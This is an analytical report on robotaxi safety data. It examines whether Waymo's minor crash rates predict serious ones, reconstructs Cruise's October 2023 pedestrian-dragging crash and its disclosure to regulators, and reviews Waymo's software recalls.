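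Passengers are the other source of serious harm that Waymo could help reduce. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault*, an earlier review of 45 crashes, found three in which a passenger opened a door into someone's path, usually a cyclist's. Two of these were among the seven crashes that caused significant injuries. Minor rear-end collisions don't indicate this risk, but a log of doors opened just before a cyclist passed would.

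Among the 78 more recent crashes, Understanding AI found only one in which a moving Waymo hit another road user and could plausibly share the blame. On January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo struck a nine-year-old crossing mid-block near a Santa Monica school (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). Waymo says the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before impact, and the child had minor injuries. If the child had stepped out slightly later, the car would have hit them at closer to 17 mph.

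## Do minor and serious crash rates move together in Waymo's data?

If Waymo's minor and serious crash rates move together, whatever the causes, the company could use its injury crashes to estimate the risk of serious crashes. It had about nine injury crashes a month in early summer 2026, and has had three serious crashes in total. Testing whether the rates move together requires crash counts at several levels of severity and the number of miles driven. Waymo publishes both on its Safety Impact Hub, which it updates about every three months.

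### How Waymo adjusts the comparison

Some of the adjustments behind Waymo's human benchmark change the ratio of minor to serious crashes as well as the rates themselves.

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides human drivers' injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Waymo doesn't adjust the rates for serious crashes or airbag-deployment crashes. It knows of no underreporting estimate for airbag crashes, although it thinks human drivers probably underreport those too.

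Waymo also weights the human crash rates by district, using cells of about half a square mile. On data up to July 2024, this adjustment raised the human injury crash rate by 29% but the airbag crash rate by only 18%, according to Waymo's release notes (Waymo, 2025). The districts where Waymo drives most therefore have relatively more light injury crashes, so the ratio of minor to serious crashes varies with location even among human drivers.

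The definition of a serious crash could miss some of Waymo's, because Waymo requests a police report only if its own federal filing describes the worst injury as serious or fatal. If Waymo filed an injury as "moderate" and an officer rated it "incapacitating", the crash would not count. The human benchmark does not have this initial filter.

Until 2025, Waymo also compared its least severe crashes, those with any property damage at all, with human crashes. It stopped when NHTSA's new reporting thresholds let companies leave out some light contacts in which another car struck theirs, because no human crash data follow the same rule.

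### The fleet's pyramid

Waymo gives its serious-crash rate as 0.01 per million miles, which is too rounded to work with, but two other figures on the hub yield the counts. Waymo had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same 271.3 million miles, a reduction of 82.12%. So:

$$\text{human drivers: } \frac{841}{0.8212} \approx 1{,}024 \qquad \text{Waymo: } 1{,}024 - 841 = 183$$

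It had 55 fewer serious crashes, a reduction of 94.82%:

$$\text{human drivers: } \frac{55}{0.9482} \approx 58 \qquad \text{Waymo: } 58 - 55 = 3$$

In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a paper about setting insurance prices, Jang (2026) estimated a rate of 5.6 per million miles for all reported Waymo collisions, with a plausible range of 4.8 to 6.3. Jang counted 648 crashes in the federal reports from four cities between June 2025 and April 2026, and estimated the distance at 116 million miles by interpolating between Waymo's mileage announcements.

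That mileage looks low. Successive editions of Waymo's hub show that the four cities covered 88 million miles between October 2025 and March 2026, and they probably covered more than 40 million in the remaining months. A total of about 135 million miles would make the rate 4.8, the bottom of Jang's range.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Waymo, number | Human drivers, per million miles | Human drivers, expected number | Reduction |
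|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported collision | about 4.8 | about 1,300 | – | – | – |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 183 | 3.77 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 80 | 1.61 | 437 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo | 0.05 | 13 | 1.06 | 286 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 3 | 0.21 | 58 | 95% |

Waymo had about 61 injury crashes for every serious one. Human drivers would have had about 18, or 12 without correcting for unreported injuries.

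### Across levels of severity

Compared with human drivers, Waymo reduced serious crashes by a larger proportion than injury crashes. If its injury crashes were as likely to be serious as human drivers' are, its 183 injury crashes would have included about 10 serious ones (183 × 58 ÷ 1,024), and the chance of three or fewer would have been about 0.8%. It had three. An estimate of Waymo's serious crash rate based on its injury crashes would have been correct in putting the rate far below the human one, but about three times too high.

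The 0.8% probability assumes that Waymo counted every serious crash, but it may have missed some because it didn't get a police report in time or never requested one. Two more serious crashes would raise the probability to about 5%, so the evidence that Waymo's ratio differs from the human ratio is good but fragile.

Waymo's early data also showed larger reductions for more serious crashes. Over the first 7 million miles, Waymo (2023) reported 57% fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers and 85% fewer injury crashes. The reduction doesn't grow steadily with severity, though, because the current reductions for injuries and for airbag deployments in any vehicle are both 82%. The larger reduction for the most serious crashes is consistent with Waymo having almost eliminated intersection crashes but not rear-end ones.

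These results all compare one fleet with one human population, so together they give only one observation of whether minor and serious crash rates move together. Comparisons between cities and between periods add a few more.

### Across cities

The table lists the cities by Waymo's injury rate. The rates for reported collisions are rough estimates. Jang divided the miles according to each city's share of Waymo's total mileage up to December 2025, which assigns Phoenix 40%, but Phoenix supplied only 27% of the miles between October 2025 and March 2026. The estimates here use the newer shares and the higher total mileage.

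| City (million miles) | Reported collisions per million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Airbags deployed in the Waymo | Serious crashes | Human injury crashes per million miles | Human serious crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (67.1) | 4.6 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 | 2.49 | 0.15 |
| Atlanta (8.6) | – | 0.81 | – | 0 | 6.44 | 0.22 |
| San Francisco (82.4) | 5.9 | 0.67 | 5 | 2 | 6.71 | 0.39 |
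| Phoenix (92.1) | 3.6 | 0.56 | 7 | 1 | 1.95 | 0.10 |
| Austin (21.1) | 5.1 | 0.52 | 0–1 | 0 | 3.25 | 0.17 |

Among human drivers, the two rates move together. San Francisco has the highest rate of both injury crashes and serious crashes, followed by Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Human drivers have 17 to 20 injury crashes for each serious one in four of the cities and about 29 in Atlanta. This is the best support for the accident pyramid in Waymo's data, but both rates come from the same police files and use the same district weighting, which would push them in the same direction.

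Waymo's cities don't follow this order. Los Angeles has the highest injury rate of the five and no serious crashes in 67 million miles. But this is very weak evidence, because Los Angeles has had only 58 injury crashes. At the fleet's overall ratio of one serious crash to 61 injury crashes, we would expect about one serious crash there, with about a 39% chance of none.

Airbag deployments in the Waymo itself are more common, so they allow a somewhat better test. If Los Angeles had the same rate as the other cities, we would expect between four and five Waymos there to have deployed an airbag, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1%. None did. This evidence is weaker than the 1% implies, because Los Angeles stands out only after looking through several cities and measures. Still, it suggests that a city's injury rate can be high because its injury crashes are mostly gentle.

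Reported collision rates don't closely track injury crash rates across cities either. Austin seems to have more reported collisions per mile than Los Angeles or Phoenix, but it has the lowest injury crash rate. Austin had only 74 reported collisions and about 11 injury crashes, so the mismatch could easily be due to chance.

### Over time

When Waymo published its results up to 220.6 million miles in June 2026, it emphasised "consistency of safety performance" as its service expanded, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). The results have been consistent partly because each edition includes all the miles in the previous one. If Waymo's injury rate had doubled between April and June 2026, its reported reduction since 2020 would have fallen only from 82% to 78%.

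Subtracting each edition's totals from the next edition's leaves only the new miles and crashes. The first row of the table comes from *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a 2025 study by Waymo's researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, with counts taken from the news report *Waymo is still good at avoiding serious distraction and death*. The other rows come from Waymo's editions for the periods ending in September and December 2025, and in March and June 2026. Every row excludes Atlanta because Waymo added it only in 2026.

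| Period | Million miles | Injury crashes (per million miles) | Airbag crashes, any vehicle (per million miles) | Serious crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to January 2025 | 56.7 | 48 (0.85) | 18 (0.32) | 2 |
| February to September 2025 | 70.5 | 46 (0.65) | 21 (0.30) | 1 |
| October to December 2025 | 43.5 | 28 (0.64) | 9 (0.21) | 0 |
| January to March 2026 | 44.5 | 29 (0.65) | 17 (0.38) | 0 |
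| April to June 2026 | 47.5 | 25 (0.53) | 13 (0.27) | 0 |

The injury rate and the serious crash rate appear to have fallen together. The injury rate dropped by more than a third, and all three serious crashes happened in the first half of the mileage. The changing mix of cities doesn't explain the lower injury rate, because a growing share of the miles came from Los Angeles, where the rate is highest.

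Chance could explain both declines. If the serious-crash rate had been constant, all three serious crashes would have fallen in the first two periods about 11% of the time. For injuries, a gap as large as the one between the first period and the rest would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The most recent zeros are also the least certain, since police reports may still be missing. The airbag rate shows no trend. It nearly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026 while the injury rate hardly moved, but with only 9 and 17 airbag crashes in those quarters, that could also be noise.

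The table's figures come from subtracting one edition from the next, so if Waymo reclassifies an old crash, the change appears in the wrong period. In October 2024, Waymo reviewed how it counted injuries and reclassified six earlier crashes as injury crashes. The periods also mix software versions, so a change in the rate can't be attributed to any one version.

### How much three crashes can show

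If crashes happen independently and at a steady average rate, the number in a given distance follows a Poisson distribution. With an expected number λ, the probability of exactly k crashes is

$$P(k) = \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^k}{k!}$$

For an observed count of three, the exact 95% interval for λ is 0.62 to 8.77. At the lower limit, the probability of three or more crashes is 2.5%, and at the upper limit, the probability of three or fewer is 2.5%. Over 271.3 million miles, this means Waymo's true serious-crash rate could be anywhere from one per 440 million miles to one per 31 million, a fourteenfold range. The same method gives 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, where the upper limit is only about a third higher than the lower.

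Even one serious crash per 31 million miles would be far below the human benchmark of about one per 5 million. Waymo is right that it has driven enough miles to make this comparison with statistical confidence, but detecting a change in its own fleet's serious crash rate is much harder.

Suppose Waymo wants to know whether its crash rate has doubled, and it accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real doubling. It would have to drive enough miles to expect about nine crashes at the old rate, and raise the alarm if it has 15 or more.

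| Type of crash | Miles needed to detect a doubling | Time needed at Waymo's pace in April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 13 million | About 3½ weeks |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 31 million | About 8 weeks |
| Serious injury or death | 820 million | About 4 years |

Even the 820 million miles is optimistic, because the calculation treats the old serious-crash rate as known. Suppose the rate doubled tomorrow and Waymo then drove enough miles to know the new rate exactly. If that new rate had applied from the start, Waymo would have expected six serious crashes in its first 271 million miles, and it would have had three or fewer about 15% of the time. So no amount of future driving could detect the doubling with the usual 95% confidence, because there is too little data on the old rate.

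Minor events are attractive because a doubling of Waymo's injury crash rate would be clear within a month. But it would take years to find out whether the serious crash rate had doubled too, and by then Waymo would have replaced the software several times. Waymo's data therefore can't justify relying on minor events to predict serious crashes. Estimating the ratio of injury crashes to serious ones to within about 50% would take around 16 serious crashes, or 1.4 billion miles at the current serious crash rate.

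Deaths are rarer still. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare fatal crashes with human drivers' and therefore doesn't report them separately. At the national rate of a little over one death per 100 million miles, a fleet would have had about three in Waymo's mileage. Waymos were involved in two fatal crashes up to June 2026, and two against three says very little. (The national figure also includes rural roads and freeways, so it is a poor benchmark for city streets.)

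If human drivers had one fatal crash per 100 million miles on Waymo's streets and Waymo's true rate was 80% lower, Waymo would need to drive about 630 million miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate was lower at all. If its true rate was 50% lower, it would need about 1.9 billion miles.

Waymo also offers evidence that doesn't depend on miles driven. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results bear more directly on deaths than a count of minor collisions does, but Waymo was simulating its own software. The simulations also covered only the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, so they could miss new kinds that the software might cause.

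### Insurance claims

Insurance claims are a separate way to compare minor and more serious harm. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to compare liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. Jang reports nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims, rates 88% and 92% below the human ones. An earlier study over 3.8 million miles found 76% fewer property-damage claims and no bodily-injury claims.

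Liability claims depend largely on who was at fault, so they leave out most crashes in which someone else hit a Waymo. This makes them a closer measure of how well the software drives. Jang reports about 0.43 claims per million miles, roughly a tenth of the rate of reported crashes, which is more than 5 per million miles.

Property-damage and bodily-injury claims fell by nearly the same proportion, as a fixed ratio would predict. Human drivers would have had about 75 property-damage claims and 25 bodily-injury claims, or three to one, and Waymo's nine to two isn't meaningfully different. But with only two bodily-injury claims, it would be hard to rule out any plausible ratio. The 95% interval for two events runs from 0.24 to 7.2, so the true reduction in bodily-injury claims could be anywhere from about 71% to 99%. Bodily-injury claims can also be for injuries as minor as a sore neck, so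 the study shows that two fairly minor kinds of harm fell together, and it can't be extended to deaths.

### Objections to the data

Quartz reported that critics want more independent evaluation because much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners. Waymo replies that the law requires it to report these crashes, that NHTSA can act against a company that misreports them, and that anyone can download the report numbers and redo the calculations. Its methods have also passed peer review, and the insurers' institute, using its own benchmark, found large reductions too. This is good support for the crash counts, but the mileage and the first judgement of whether an injury was serious still come from Waymo.

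The correction for unreported human crashes is a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities. Dropping the correction would lower the injury reduction from 82% to about 74%. It would not affect the serious-crash reduction, so the gap between the two would widen. Any uncertainty in the human crash pyramid comes mostly from the number of minor injuries.

CleanTechnica suggested that Waymo would look less impressive beside new cars with modern safety features. When the insurance study compared Waymo with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, the reductions shrank only slightly, to 86% for property damage and 90% for bodily injury. Another objection is that many Waymos have nobody inside to injure. Waymo responds that its airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This reasonably answers the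 objection for the overall benefit, but not for injuries per crash.

Waymo has driven few freeway miles so far, and the comparison fairly leaves out freeways on both sides. But a rear-end collision at 65 mph is far more dangerous than one at a red light. Waymo's ratio of 61 injury crashes to each serious one is already uncertain, and it probably won't hold once its cars spend much of their time on freeways.

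## Did Cruise's earlier incidents point to the October 2023 pedestrian dragging?

Waymo has had too few serious crashes to test whether its minor ones predict them. Engineers reconstructed Cruise's October 2023 pedestrian dragging to the hundredth of a second, which makes it possible to look for an earlier event with the same cause.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, then moved forward again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's redacted.

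### The first collision

The two cars were waiting side by side at a red light, with the robotaxi in the right-hand lane. After the light turned green, the pedestrian started crossing the far side of the junction against a "Do Not Walk" signal. The table draws on *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, in which Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, merged the timelines in the two reports.

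| Seconds from contact | Robotaxi's speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | Pedestrian enters the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | 13.5 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane |
| −4.7 | 15 | Oncoming traffic makes her pause in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Robotaxi's software commands braking and steering |
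| 0 | 18.6 | Robotaxi's front bumper hits her |
| 0.23 | – | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | It stops |
| 1.83 | – | It starts to pull over, reaching 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | 0 | It stops for good |

The robotaxi accelerated while the pedestrian was crossing its lane because its software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. Koopman argues that this may have broken California law, which requires drivers approaching someone in a crosswalk to slow down or do whatever else is needed to keep them safe.

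The software was tracking the pedestrian and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision. But it only checked whether either would get in the robotaxi's way, so it did not respond to a collision one lane over. After the Nissan hit her, the software repeatedly lost track of her before braking for an unidentified object in the road.

Exponent calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had braked when she landed in its lane. It also concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. The findings are hard to reconcile, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before she landed. By a rough calculation, when the Nissan hit her, the robotaxi was about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her, and it needed about 7 metres to stop at the average braking force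 it later achieved.

Exponent's view that a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too is more convincing. Drivers typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, but software should not need that long.

### Why the robotaxi moved again

After any collision, Cruise's software estimated where the impact was and how severe, then either kept the car still or pulled it over. It located the impact by checking which objects it had been tracking just beforehand. In October 2023, the pedestrian was so close to the bumper that the lidars, which measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact and pulled the car over. For a frontal impact, it would have made an emergency stop.

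The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but its map misplaced the lane's edge, so the software kept looking for somewhere to stop. It moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. It was already pulling over when remote assistance staff in Arizona connected. It stopped after 20 feet only because the pedestrian's body made a wheel slip, which the software treated as a problem with the car. According to Koopman, it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

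Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, so the system was working as designed. When choosing a response, the software treated any object it hit other than a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. Its engineers had therefore allowed a car to drive off by itself after hitting what might be a person, at least when the car judged the impact to be on the side. Koopman argues that a remote assistant should have had to approve any further movement.

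The first collision and the dragging had largely separate causes. Better braking might have prevented both, but the Cruise car would not have dragged the pedestrian if it had stayed still after hitting her.

### The record before October

Quinn Emanuel described the October crash as the most severe in Cruise's history, so the earlier incidents did less harm.

In 2022, a Cruise car and another vehicle collided after the Cruise car stopped partway through an unprotected left turn. Cruise updated the software that July and, at NHTSA's suggestion, filed a recall in August because the software could mispredict the other vehicle's path. Cruise called the crash "singular" and argued that its car had chosen the option with the least potential for a serious collision.

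In March 2023, a Cruise car collided with a bus. According to a copy of NHTSA's recall summary, *Ads software error may cause crash*, the software could misjudge the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses with a hinge in the middle, and the recall covered 300 cars. Cruise searched its past driving data and ran simulations, found no other collision with this cause in over a million driverless miles, and called the problem exceptionally rare. Its response is a good example of following up a crash that reveals a specific software fault.

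In August 2023, a fire engine hit a Cruise car that had entered a junction on a green light. Fortune (2023) reported that an ambulance took away the car's only passenger, whose injuries Cruise believed were not severe. Cruise then agreed to halve its fleet at the California DMV's request.

On August 26, a pedestrian stepped into a crosswalk in front of a Cruise car as the light changed. The car swerved, then braked, and hit the pedestrian at 1.4 mph, according to Koopman's blog, Safe Autonomy (2023). This pedestrian was also taken away by ambulance.

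NHTSA had also been investigating hard braking by Cruise's cars since December 2022. It eventually concluded that the braking had contributed to 10 crashes, 4 of which involved a vulnerable road user and caused an injury.

Many other incidents were not crashes. According to KTVZ, San Francisco's fire department counted 83 times in 2023 that automated vehicles, not only Cruise's, blocked or impeded its work. The City and County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a set of slides for a state hearing that August, put the number of incidents reported to the city at almost 600. The city didn't know how many times driverless cars had stopped unexpectedly, because the operators did not disclose the number.

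NHTSA opened an inquiry into Cruise's behaviour around pedestrians on October 16, two weeks after the dragging. The evidence in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2023) was the August and October collisions and two public videos of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Press reports after the crash claimed that Cruise had known its software was weak around children. In its *Information Request ID PE23018-02* (2023) that November, NHTSA asked Cruise for documents on how well its software could identify children and people in unusual poses, such as a pedestrian who has fallen.

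### Which of these had the same cause?

The left-turn and bus crashes happened because the software mispredicted how another vehicle would move, and the fire-engine crash also raised questions about how the software responded to other traffic. None of them involved the decision to move after a collision.

The August 26 contact and the crosswalk videos are more like the first collision in October, because they also raised doubts about how cautiously the cars drove near pedestrians. Safe Autonomy asked whether gentler acceleration could have prevented the August contact. If Cruise had responded by making its cars slow down for anyone in a crosswalk ahead, the October car would have been going more slowly and might well have stopped in time. That could have prevented the dragging even if nobody had found the fault that caused it.

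Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) dated the affected software to October 2021, two years before the crash, and said it was in all 950 recalled cars. Cruise spent three weeks searching old driving data and running simulations for similar cases, and again called the crash "singular". It estimated that the fault would lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of at least one such collision in Cruise's first 5 million miles was between 5% and 39%. Cruise made this estimate itself after the crash, but it suggests that the company could easily have driven for years without a collision that revealed the fault.

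A precursor might have been an incident in which a car hit a traffic cone or a fallen scooter, recorded a side impact and pulled over with the object still under its bumper. Nobody would have been hurt, but the same sequence could have seriously injured a person.

NHTSA later analysed 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified, some about avoiding pedestrians and others about what its cars did after collisions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, including five collisions, three of which caused an injury. Any case involving a cone or a scooter would most likely be among the other 1,646 reports, but the agency's summary mentions none.

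The hazard was in the design, as with Uber's failure to plan for jaywalkers, so Cruise could have found it without an earlier incident. Its engineers could have used a dummy on a closed course to test what the car would do with a person underneath it, or noticed that their rules let the car move after a possible impact with a pedestrian.

The complaints about blocked streets might have led Cruise in the wrong direction. A company that wants fewer cars stopped in traffic will want them to pull over whenever they can, as the October car did. The complaints can't have caused that design, since most came after 2021, but a company judged by how often its cars blocked a lane would have had a reason to keep it. Counting hard stops would also have penalised the early braking that could have saved the pedestrian.

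### What the benchmark study showed

Cruise's overall collision record looked good before the crash. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute, with General Motors and Virginia Tech, had studied 5.6 million miles driven by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. On September 27, five days before the dragging, UMTRI (2023) presented the work as a benchmark for low-speed driving in a dense city. Cruise concluded from it that these drivers had a collision at least once every 20,000 miles.

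Cruise estimated that its driverless cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ridehail drivers in San Francisco, 94% fewer in which its car was the primary contributor, and 74% fewer with a meaningful risk of injury, according to PR Newswire's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco*. A Cruise vice president said the cars had outperformed the average human driver in the city "by a large margin" over their first million driverless miles (IoT World Today's *GM's Cruise Reveals Its Driverless Safety Record*). Based on these claims, a passenger or city official could reasonably have expected Cruise's cars to be less likely to hurt someone badly, too.

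The comparison was better than most in some ways. The researchers recorded collisions directly, so they did not depend on drivers reporting scrapes to the police, and they limited the study to the kind of streets where Cruise operated. Cruise also considered each collision's potential to cause serious injury.

A million miles is far too little driving to show anything about serious crashes. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco, ordinary drivers would have about a 68% chance of driving a million miles without one.

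Even a precise collision rate could not have revealed this fault, because the faulty software only operated after a collision. How often a car would drag someone depended on how often the cars hit anything, how often that was a person lying in front of the car, and how often the software then misjudged the impact and pulled over. Cruise's study measured the first, and its figures imply roughly 20 collisions per million miles, nearly all without a pedestrian. A lower collision rate would have made the dragging less likely, but it would also have given Cruise fewer chances to see how its cars behaved after hitting something.

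Cruise's serious-crash rate might not have looked alarming even after the October dragging. At the rate in Waymo's human benchmark, human drivers would have had about two serious crashes over 5 million miles in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues found two serious-injury crashes involving Cruise's cars in the federal reports. These counts are tiny and the mileage is approximate, but they show that a fleet can have an ordinary serious-crash rate and still have a fault that needs fixing immediately.

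### What Cruise told people about it

More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on October 3, according to Quinn Emanuel. In those meetings, Cruise tried to play a 45-second video of the whole event and "let the video speak for itself". In three of the meetings, poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and no one from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Reporters saw a version that ended before the robotaxi hit the pedestrian.

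Cruise executives focused on showing that the Nissan's driver was to blame. Early news stories had wrongly left the Nissan out, so correcting them was reasonable, but the driver's fault did not explain why the robotaxi moved again. A crash that someone else caused can still expose a dangerous fault in the robotaxi, so sorting crashes only by blame would have misclassified this one.

Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not show an intent to mislead regulators. But it was working for Cruise and General Motors and did not interview the regulators. Bryant Walker Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm's report also did not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

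The written record was no more reliable at first. Smith noted that Cruise mentioned the dragging in its 30-day report to NHTSA, but Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the pedestrian. According to Safe Autonomy, the sentence about the dragging was redacted from the federal filing as confidential. Without that sentence, an outside analyst would have read about a robotaxi that braked hard but couldn't avoid someone thrown into its path.

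Cruise also claimed that the October pedestrian injury was the first in more than 5 million miles, and Quinn Emanuel repeated the claim. But NHTSA had counted the August 26 contact as an injury when it opened its inquiry. Cruise may have judged that the person wasn't really hurt, but its claim still depended on leaving out a case that involved an ambulance.

The California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying this was partly because the company had failed to disclose the dragging. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later. Chief executive Kyle Vogt resigned, nine other executives lost their jobs, and the company laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). By the time NHTSA closed its pedestrian inquiry in January 2025, Cruise had ceased operations and none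 of its software was running on public roads.

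## Have Waymo's minor collisions and near misses led to fixes that held?

Cruise found no earlier event that exposed the fault behind its worst crash. Waymo has had many minor events that exposed faults, and it changed its software or operating limits after most of them. But these warnings prevent harm only if the fixes last, so it matters whether the cars later repeated the same dangerous behavior.

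Most of the evidence comes from recalls. US manufacturers must report a safety defect to NHTSA along with a remedy, and this counts as a recall even if no car goes back to a workshop. Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates them remotely, often weeks before it files the recall. Nearly all of them run the same software, so each recall covers nearly the whole driverless fleet at the time. Differences in vehicle counts between recalls therefore reflect the fleet's growth rather than the severity of the faults.

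| Recall | What the cars did | Vehicles | Earliest event cited | Remedy in every car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Hit a pickup truck under tow | 444 | December 2023 | January 12, 2024 |
| June 2024 | Hit a utility pole | 672 | May 2024 | June 6, 2024 |
| May 2025 | Hit chains and gates | 1,212 | December 2022 | December 26, 2024 |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | 3,067 | September 2025 | November 17, 2025 |
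| May 2026 | Drove into flood water | 3,791 | April 2026 | Temporary limits only |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | 3,871 | April 2026 | June 29, 2026 |
| November 2026 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | None yet |
| November 2026 | Moved off after an officer's stop signal | 4,488 | May 2026 | November 6, 2026 |

### A towed truck, a pole and some chains

On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The pickup was angled into the next lane, where a Waymo coming up from behind hit it at low relative speed. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), its software had wrongly predicted the movement of a towed vehicle that wasn't in line with the tow truck.

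Both Waymos made the same mistake with that truck because they ran the same software, whereas two human drivers would have made separate mistakes. A single minor collision can therefore reveal a lot about the whole fleet. Waymo began releasing a fix nine days after the collisions.

Waymo has issued no later recall involving a towed vehicle. This is some evidence that the fix held, since Waymo had driven only about 7 million driverless miles by late 2023 and has driven more than 250 million since. But another such collision would not necessarily lead to a recall, and Waymo called this towing arrangement exceptionally rare.

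The pole collision happened in a Phoenix alley on May 21, 2024, when an empty Waymo was pulling over at low speed. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), Waymo listed four conditions that had to hold together:

- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
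- Nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

Waymo added the missing edges to its map and changed how the software responds to poles and similar objects. The software change matters more, because it should also keep the car from hitting a pole that is mapped incorrectly. Both changes reached every car within 16 days of the collision.

Waymo took much longer to fix its collisions with chains and gates. In May 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, with no injuries (*Unexpected ADS behavior*, 2024). Ten days later the agency asked Waymo about seven collisions with chains or gates since December 2022, and Waymo later disclosed nine more. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo vaguely attributed the problem to how the software either detected the barrier or responded to it. Waymo said it had already identified the problem and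 was working on it when the inquiry began.

The last of the 16 collisions came on December 11, 2024, five weeks into the rollout of the new software. Waymo didn't state which version that car was running. It said the release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions, but gave no figure.

Outsiders could check this claim. Sixteen collisions in roughly 50 million driverless miles is about one every 3 million miles. Waymo now drives over 47 million miles a quarter, so at that rate an unrepaired fault would cause about 15 of these collisions a quarter, which should appear in the federal crash data.

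NHTSA closed the inquiry in July 2025 without further action. By then it had 367 reports, including 109 crashes, only one of which injured anyone, according to *Waymo Crash Report Investigation Closed by Safety Regulators*. The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025) reported that the agency cited the pole and barrier recalls and its own analysis of the data.

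But the 2024 list of incidents also included Waymos driving in opposing lanes near oncoming traffic and entering construction zones, and neither recall dealt with those. Four months after the inquiry closed, Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways. The construction-zone reports showed that the cars sometimes failed to recognise a closed road, but they predated the freeway service and probably involved city streets, so they couldn't show how the cars would behave at 65 mph.

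### School buses

Drivers in every US state must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, near children who were getting off, and continued down its other side. A media report prompted NHTSA to open an inquiry (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The agency judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, given that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week.

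Waymo's software had long included a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated August 20, 2025, meant to improve the software, changed how it predicted what other road users would do. The change introduced a fault in which a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and move off. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the first known event occurred on September 22, about a week after the release reached most of the fleet.

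Waymo's engineers noticed a rise in these events in October, found the cause, and released a fix between November 5 and 17 without waiting for the next scheduled release. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions caused by the fault. In deciding on the recall, its safety board also considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses.

By December 1, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 20 citations in that city alone, and Waymo had refused its request to stay off the roads while children were boarding and leaving buses, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district also complained that five incidents came after Waymo had promised that updates would solve the problem, according to The Robot Report. Some of those five may have happened before the rollout ended. Still,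 Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, so at least eight of Austin's had another cause, came after the fix, or had not yet been traced by Waymo.

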